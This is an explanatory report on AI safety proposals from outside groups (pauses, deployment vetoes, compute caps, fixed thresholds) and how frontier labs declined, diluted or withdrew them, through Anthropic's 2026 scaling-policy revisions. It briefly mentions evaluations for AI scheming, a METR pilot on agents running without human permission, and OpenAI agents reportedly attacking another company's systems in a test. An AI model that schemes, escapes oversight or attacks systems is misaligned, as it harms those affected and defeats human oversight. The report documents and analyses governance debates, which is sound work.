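# Outside AI safety proposals that frontier labs declined or diluted

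## What did outsiders ask frontier labs to accept, and what counts as refusal?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The companies expect some of these abilities to become dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' safety policies. The threats that recur most often in it are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some researchers also worry that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

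The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of what frontier labs do about AI risks is voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Since 2023, a loose collection of small safety organisations, with a tiny fraction of a lab's money and staff, has pressed the labs to accept limits on what they train and release. The labs refused most of these requests, adopted some in weaker form, and later took back some of their promises.

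### Who was asking

The organisations differ mainly in how much they need the labs' cooperation. Evaluators need a lot of it because they test models they don't own. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations from frontier lab employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies.

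Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. By its own account in *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It cited growing market demand for its evaluations and set up a team to build safety products (Apollo Research, 2026). Later that year it called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with the same access as a lab's employees.

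The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research institute that Allan Dafoe founded at Oxford in 2018. It became an independent nonprofit in 2021. It advises governments and companies, and its alumni have gone on to work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dafoe was at Google DeepMind by 2023.

Campaigners depend very little on the labs and ask for more. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. PauseAI, a protest and advocacy movement, has a written treaty proposal. ControlAI focuses on legislators and asks for a global prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a similar position after many years of theoretical work on how to make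 a very capable AI system share human goals. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) drew on MIRI's research to propose a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research, but conceded that verifying compliance would be hard.

### The four main requests

- An outright pause: labs stop training more powerful models for a set time, or until some broad condition is met, whatever their own tests show.
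- A deployment veto: someone outside the company can stop a model's release or use.
- A compute cap: nobody may use more than a set amount of computing power to train or run a model, usually counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer.
- Fixed danger thresholds: a lab names in advance the level of ability or risk at which it will take a set action, and gives up the freedom to move that level later.

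PauseAI (2024) contains versions of all four. It proposed a halt to training any model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A model counted as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or if its developers expected its abilities to exceed GPT-4's. An international agency modeled on the nuclear inspectorate would approve deployments and large training runs. Developers could not release any model with dangerous capabilities. PauseAI accepted that the list of dangerous capabilities might change as AI improved, but it wanted to take the power to change the list away from the companies.

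PauseAI addressed its proposal mainly to governments, and wrote that nobody could expect a company to give up its competitive position by pausing alone for long. ControlAI's proposed prohibition and Scher's proposed treaty were also aimed mainly at governments. Strictly speaking, a lab cannot refuse a treaty that nobody has asked it to sign. But it can adopt the substance of a measure on its own, argue publicly for or against it, or ignore it, and we can compare those responses.

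### Comparing a request with what a lab adopted

A lab can agree to a request but leave out an essential part of it. Such omissions are easier to spot when the request and the lab's policy are compared on five features: what triggers action, what action follows, who decides, what enforces the commitment, and who can change it.

Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve addressed accountability and policy updates. But METR's accountability category includes any intention to set up internal or external oversight, so a policy can qualify even if no outsider can overrule the company. The policies also differed in how firmly they committed the company to act. Meta stated that it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the risk could not be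 mitigated, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Making a policy enforceable also doesn't necessarily give outsiders the power to amend it. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developers set the framework's thresholds themselves.

These five features let us define three words for a lab's response fairly exactly. A lab *declined* a proposal if it rejected, ignored or never acted on it, so that none of the lab's commitments includes the action the outsiders asked for. It *diluted* a proposal if it adopted some version but dropped or changed a feature that the proposal's authors thought essential. *Withdrawn* describes a lab's own commitment that it later removed or replaced with a weaker one.

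In an invented example, a charity worried about biological weapons asks a lab called Larkfield to give untrained volunteers access to each new model and see how many can plan a restricted laboratory procedure with the model's help.

| Feature | The charity's request | Larkfield's first policy | Larkfield's policy two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | More than 20% of volunteers succeed | More than 20% of volunteers succeed | A "significant" rise in risk |
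| What action follows | Training and release both stop | Release stops | Larkfield reviews its safeguards |
| Who decides | An outside panel | The chief executive, on the panel's advice | The chief executive |
| What enforces it | A contract the panel can take to court | A public promise | A public promise |
| Who can change it | Larkfield and the panel jointly | Larkfield's board | Larkfield's board |

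The first policy dilutes the request. It keeps the test and the number, but the panel can no longer decide and training may continue. Two years later, Larkfield has withdrawn its promise to hold back a release. If it had never answered the charity, that would have counted as declining. If the charity had cared only about the test and about stopping releases, and had considered the panel and the contract optional, the first policy would count as full adoption. The label therefore depends on what the proposers considered essential. Where they did not make that clear, calling something diluted is a judgement that others may dispute. The label also does not mean the lab was wrong, since Larkfield may have had good reasons to think the panel was a bad idea.

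### Why it is hard to tell who influenced whom

A lab may adopt what an outsider asked for without the outsider having caused it. METR writes that it prototyped a way for developers to scale up their safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. The dates fit this account, since METR introduced the concept in 2023 and the first policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed in September of that year. Other practices have more mixed origins. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists fifty things labs should do, some taken from academic proposals and others from what labs already did or planned. It includes third-party audits partly because OpenAI had announced plans to commission them. OpenAI had also already asked the Alignment Research Center, where METR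 began as a team, to test GPT-4 before its release. Staff also move from institutes like GovAI into the labs, which makes it even harder to say which ideas came from outside.

A lab may also have acted without any prompting. Companies have their own reasons to test for dangerous abilities, including lawsuits, customers and the opinion of their employees. A general resemblance between an outsider's proposal and a lab's policy is therefore weak evidence of influence. The best evidence is a lab's acknowledgement of where it got the idea, or an unusual feature that appears in the proposal first and in the lab's policy soon after.

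Private refusals are harder still to identify, because they may leave no trace. In a pilot in early 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR described this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) disclosed that each company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact such information, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The published list of four participants would look the same whether nobody dropped out or a fifth company had joined and then left.

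METR openly said the reason was that its work depends on good relations with the companies. Its confidentiality policy is consistent with this. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR lists lab relationships and policy work among the matters the policy covers, and tells staff to comment on labs only from public information. It also warns them that confirming a lack of access to something reveals information.

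The record is skewed toward requests made in public. PauseAI publishes its demands, so anyone can check whether a lab met them. An evaluator who asks for deeper access on a video call and is refused will often not disclose it, so any count of refusals is a minimum. Private acceptances also go unreported, so the record may omit some of the evaluators' successes.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

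Before most of these disputes had played out, an early survey recorded what people in the field, including lab staff, thought labs should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, Schuett and colleagues, all at GovAI, invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to rate the survey's fifty statements, and 51 (55.4%) responded. Respondents chose from five options, which the researchers scored from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree".

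Fifty of the 51 agreed, strongly or somewhat, that labs should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models. That is 98.0%, with one person disagreeing. On whether labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", 47 agreed, or 92.2%, and two disagreed. The paper also compares the average scores of lab staff with those of the other respondents:

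| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Lab staff, average | Others, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits before deployment | 98.0% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Pause if dangerous capabilities appear | 92.2% | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 78.4% | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 72.5% | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 84.3% | 1.38 | 0.90 |

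For audits and pausing, the averages come from 25 lab staff and 22 other respondents. The two groups were almost identical on audits. Lab staff were less favourable to pausing and to informing governments, and more favourable to giving researchers access. None of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant, so they can't reliably be linked to what the labs did later. The gap on pausing is about two and a half times its standard error, which would be notable in a single test, but the researchers tested fifty statements and corrected for that. They also cautioned that tests on samples this small can miss real differences. Across all fifty statements, lab staff were more favourable than either academics or people from civil society.

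"Lab staff" may also be a narrower group than it sounds. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. The other lab respondents are anonymous, and all the lab respondents answered as individuals, not for their employers.

The larger limitation is that the statements are abstract. Schuett and colleagues kept them that way on purpose and suspected that this raised agreement. In *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, two outside reviewers rated the paper highly but pointed to bias in the sampling and to the gap between agreeing in the abstract and implementing anything. The pausing statement includes an action and a rough trigger, but it doesn't specify how dangerous is "sufficiently" dangerous, who decides, what happens to a lab that carries on regardless, or whether the lab may redefine the trigger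 afterwards. It also describes a conditional pause, which is much less than the halt PauseAI wanted.

The survey barely covered the other requests. Four in five respondents agreed that labs should increase training compute only gradually, which sets no ceiling. Respondents' further suggestions included one for caps on model size and one for "red lines" that labs would set in advance. None of the fifty statements described a practice that would have let an outsider block a release.

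## Why did no lab agree to an outright pause?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. If the labs couldn't arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

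The institute based part of its case on OpenAI's own words. The company had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The institute agreed but said that point had already come, so its stated disagreement with OpenAI was about timing.

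The Future of Life Institute asked for a narrower pause than is often assumed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the institute explained that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. The request was also imprecise. The letter covered models "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQ covered models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test because a well-trained small model can outperform a bigger one. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders would have struggled to apply either version. PauseAI's later proposal would have been easier to check because it set numerical limits on parameters and training compute.

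### How OpenAI, Google and Musk responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at an MIT event in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. He agreed that safety called for more caution, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. For part of the six months, OpenAI may therefore have done what the letter asked, but it never committed to a pause. Nobody outside the company could verify Altman's statement, and OpenAI kept building products on top of GPT-4.

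Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he did not see how a pause could work without governments. That was a fair point, and the institute had partly conceded it by naming a government moratorium as the fallback. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests. Google was therefore training a model of the kind the letter covered during the months when the institute wanted all labs to pause.

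Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date. He launched it publicly in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. The company rated the first Grok model below GPT-4, so Musk had arguably not broken the terms he signed, but he had added another well-funded competitor to the race that the letter described as out of control.

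No lab had agreed to pause by the time the six months ended in September 2023, so this report counts the request as declined. No government imposed a moratorium either.

### What later campaigners asked for

In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He called on the company to stop at once and to help end the race to build more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi started another strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They asked only that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, state publicly that the company would halt frontier development if the other major labs agreed to do the same. Neither company did what the strikers asked.

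The London demand is a useful test of the labs' main excuse, which is that they race because their rivals do. If that were a company's only reason, it should find this kind of promise easy to make, since the promise binds nobody until everyone else has agreed. DeepMind's silence suggests either that rivalry was not the whole reason or that even a conditional promise had drawbacks. It may have had some, since lawyers worry about agreements between competitors and it is unclear whether "other major labs" includes the Chinese ones. Still, in January 2026 Hassabis said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. That was close to the strikers' wording, but it did not commit DeepMind to anything.

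In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed signatories as varied as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The institute now counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter. Yet the statement set no date for stopping and no limit on the next model. A lab could keep training larger systems and maintain that none of them was superintelligent, so it is hard to say what compliance would have looked like in 2025.

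Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, tried to turn these appeals into law. A draft bill from his office, dated 24 March, quotes both the 2023 letter and the superintelligence statement in its findings (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). In August he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to pause or face action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026). *Senator Sanders Warns Tech Giants* (Bannister, 2026) describes a demand that the companies stay paused until they had the technology under control, with Congress forcing them to if they refused.

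On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* adds that the United States would have to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere.

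*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, might ban more than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people in the field would call a system that only matches humans artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Axios noted that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Read literally, the bill might ban a product that was already on sale.

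*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill set penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations and had support from current employees of the labs. These included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In early December, Sanders was still pressing for both the pause and the ban, and told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

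### Was there nothing to learn from a pause in 2023?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the pause requested in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks, so using them to study the risks of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

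The Future of Life Institute had answered the question of what to do with the time, and Amodei's argument meets only part of its answer. The letter listed three kinds of work:

- Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.
- Researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy.
- Developers and policymakers would speed up the building of institutions. The list included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

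Amodei's objection is strongest against the research. If dangerous behaviour appears only in stronger models, six more months with GPT-4 would have taught researchers little about it. The objection has some force against the safety protocols too, because people who have never seen an AI agent attack a network may write the wrong rules for preventing it. It has much less force against the institutions, because hiring a regulator's staff, licensing auditors and settling who pays for damage all take time and don't require a model that can deceive anyone. Amodei wrote that more time for public deliberation was "surely a good thing", and that would have been just as true in 2023.

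The institutional case is open to better objections than the one he made. Governments can pass laws while training continues, as California showed in 2025, so a pause may not have been needed for that purpose. Six months was also very little time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) notes that the inspection systems behind nuclear arms treaties took decades to build. The institute had asked for "at least" six months but did not say what would happen if the regulators weren't ready by then.

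Amodei still opposed a pause in 2026, when by his own account models were no longer too weak to learn from. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. These reasons would have applied equally well in 2023. Since his opposition continued after the models improved, they probably explain more of Anthropic's position than the weakness of the early models does.

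### What lab leaders endorsed instead

Anthropic came closer than any other frontier lab to endorsing a pause when it published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June 2026. The paper discusses the risks of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development while institutions and safety research caught up. They expected that Anthropic would stop if there were a way to verify that other labs at or near the frontier had stopped too.

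This was close to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which had also called for a pause that was verifiable and included all the key actors. But the institute wanted labs to start immediately and governments to step in if they didn't. Anthropic wanted the means of verification first, and offered a prediction about its own behaviour, "we expect that we would", which is weaker than a promise. It said verification would be difficult because labs can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, the chips and data have many innocent uses, and whoever cheats could gain the lead. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They didn't specify any of the three, but promised research and a series of meetings on the wider problem. They thought one lab could pause alone immediately, but that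 this would achieve much less and mostly change which lab was in front.

In September, Amodei moved from a possible pause to what he called pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. He had become convinced that AI companies needed to slow down because he had seen development accelerate since the summer as AI took on more of the work of building AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems during a test in July. His plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

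1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

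Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all agreed to pacing within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Pacing was much milder than the 2023 request. Amodei had written that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

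Part 2 turned the plan into an outline for a US law with five principles. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Parekh summarises the fifth principle as barring companies from going ahead with a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

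The remaining principle, and the newest, was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment. During the wait, staff can still do research with the previous model and train the next one.

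Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect was modest because researchers kept working with an AI model only slightly behind the newest one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the AI Futures Project itself, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates were medians from very wide ranges, and they generously assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

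The two analyses share a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also tested only the waiting period, and an agency could lengthen it or use the other principles to slow development further. But Amodei had said that an extra year or two could make a large difference, and by these estimates his most concrete proposal would add a few months.

### How pacing compares with the 2023 request

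| Feature | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | A significantly more capable model, or dangerous capabilities without matching safety |
| What action follows | Training stops for at least six months | A 60 to 90 day wait before the model helps build others; training or release blocked if safety lags |
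| Who decides | The labs, then governments if the labs don't act | A government agency |
| What enforces it | Public verification, then a moratorium | Federal law, mandatory tests and embedded evaluators |
| Who can change it | Not stated | Congress; the agency can lengthen the wait |

Amodei proposes a weaker action than the institute did. The institute's essential request was that all frontier training stop, whatever a company's tests showed. Under Amodei's proposal, training continues unless somebody finds a problem. If pacing is a response to the 2023 letter at all, it is a diluted version of the institute's request.

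Amodei's proposal compares well with the institute's on who decides and what enforces the decision. The institute first asked the labs to organise the pause themselves, while Amodei would give a public agency legal power over training inside companies, including his own. In 2023 that would have seemed radical for a lab's chief executive to want. But the table compares a request with a proposed law. Congress had not passed any of it by early December 2026, so the labs had not given up any of these powers.

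### Replies to pacing

Some pause advocates thought Amodei had described the danger correctly but proposed far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he had complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h when the only safe option was to stop. After Part 2, he revised his estimate of the speed Amodei wanted to 85 km/h.

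Lifland's alternative was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then go as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei disagree because they have different estimates of how long the safety work will take. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would need many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view no purely domestic plan can work. If Amodei is correct that the right choices can make the risks very small without such a delay, a domestic slowdown looks much more reasonable. Neither can yet show how long it will take to make a superintelligent system reliably safe.

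*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attacks the strategy behind the essays. Amodei defends what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that careful practices can succeed commercially and other labs copy them to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He still agrees with much of the detail in Part 2, including its demand that federal law leave states free to go further.

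Other critics did not believe the labs meant it. When Anthropic raised the idea of a global pause in June, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he doubted it was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspected a commercial purpose and wrote that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", meaning it would protect the companies already in front.

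The evidence on motive is mixed. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so its direct costs would fall on Anthropic and its closest rivals. That counts against the simplest version of the moat theory, in which large companies use paperwork to burden small ones. But if every company near the frontier slowed down together, the leaders would keep their lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that Part 2 appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh. Investors evidently did not think the plan would ruin the company, but they might have reacted the same way whether the proposal was sincere or cynical.

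A third group opposed slowing down at all. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented from the September endorsements, and Parekh writes that Washington then called the whole thing a hoax. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had already mocked Anthropic's June warning. *What's Happening Now* quotes him describing a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons and then races ahead anyway. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress mostly followed him. The Democrats were due to take over both chambers in January 2027. But the administration did not reject every part of the plan. By the end of November, Amodei could point to a White House accord on superintelligence that recommended steps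 similar to embedded evaluators.

The most serious argument against an American pause is that the United States could lose to China, a fear Amodei shares. He estimates that US labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese competitors, so a six-month halt in the United States alone could use up half or all of that lead. A halt that China joined would not have that problem, which is why Lifland wants negotiations to start at once and why Anthropic made verification its condition in June. Governments had made little visible progress toward a joint halt. Part 2 welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other, but neither country had agreed to let the other check what it was training.

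## What became of promises to pause if safeguards fell behind?

The labs turned down every request for an outright pause but were more receptive to a conditional one, in which a company keeps training new models and stops only if their dangerous abilities outpace its safeguards. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own versions. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, and by then its rivals had weakened theirs too.

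### How outsiders designed the conditional pause

ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, set out the idea in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". A developer would state which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improved. People who disagreed about how risky AI was could still support such a policy, because someone who thought the dangerous abilities were decades away had little reason not to promise to stop when they arrived.

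The original design already let a lab continue scaling in some circumstances. ARC Evals recognized that careful companies might stop while careless ones raced ahead, and suggested that developers include an exception for that case. A company that used the exception would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was doing so, and that its scaling was no longer safe.

Two researchers at GovAI wanted the careless companies to stop as well. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme with five steps:

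1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and puts safety precautions in place, perhaps with outside help.
5. Everyone resumes work only after reaching a set safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

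Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market, which a company can't do once it has published a model's weights for anyone to download. Because the scheme was intrusive, Alaga and Schuett wanted only rare and serious findings to trigger it. They did not specify how dangerous a model had to be to trigger a pause, or how similar another model had to be for its developer to pause too.

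They described four ways to run the scheme, from purely voluntary to legally required:

| Version | Who tells the other labs | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Results become public | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
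| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least, because a developer could test its own models leniently and nobody could force it to pause. They thought a mutual auditor came close to the best balance between usefulness and feasibility, and that governments should eventually make pausing a legal duty. In the meantime, they asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to make a pausing commitment a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body those companies had just founded. They also acknowledged that the scheme's benefits had no empirical support yet and that antitrust law might stand in the way.

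No frontier lab is known to have signed a pausing agreement or given an auditor this power. Each lab wrote its own policy, chose its own trigger and judged for itself whether a model had reached it. The labs therefore declined coordinated pausing. Anthropic's first policy was much closer to the looser design ARC Evals had described, and could reasonably count as full adoption of it.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and 2024

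Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It matched levels of model ability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, covered models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safeguards.

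The first policy had one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post by Williams and Freund. Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception was close to the one ARC Evals had suggested, and it no longer required the rival to be malicious or about to cause a catastrophe.

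The promise did change what Anthropic built. When announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credited it with pushing the company to develop filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But the promise is not known to have caused a pause. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that it would at some point. Mowshowitz reports that by April 2026, a prediction market on the question stood at about zero.

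### How version 3.0 changed the wording

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had revised the policy four more times by July.

| Version | When Anthropic said it would stop | What it said about other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fell behind | Might loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
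| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever safeguards fell behind | Might lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards and it did not | "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally", of its safety recommendations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0 | Would "strongly consider pausing" |

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise. It describes three situations:

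- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
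- A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard but will not necessarily delay anything.

The bar for "highly capable" is high. In version 3.0 it meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

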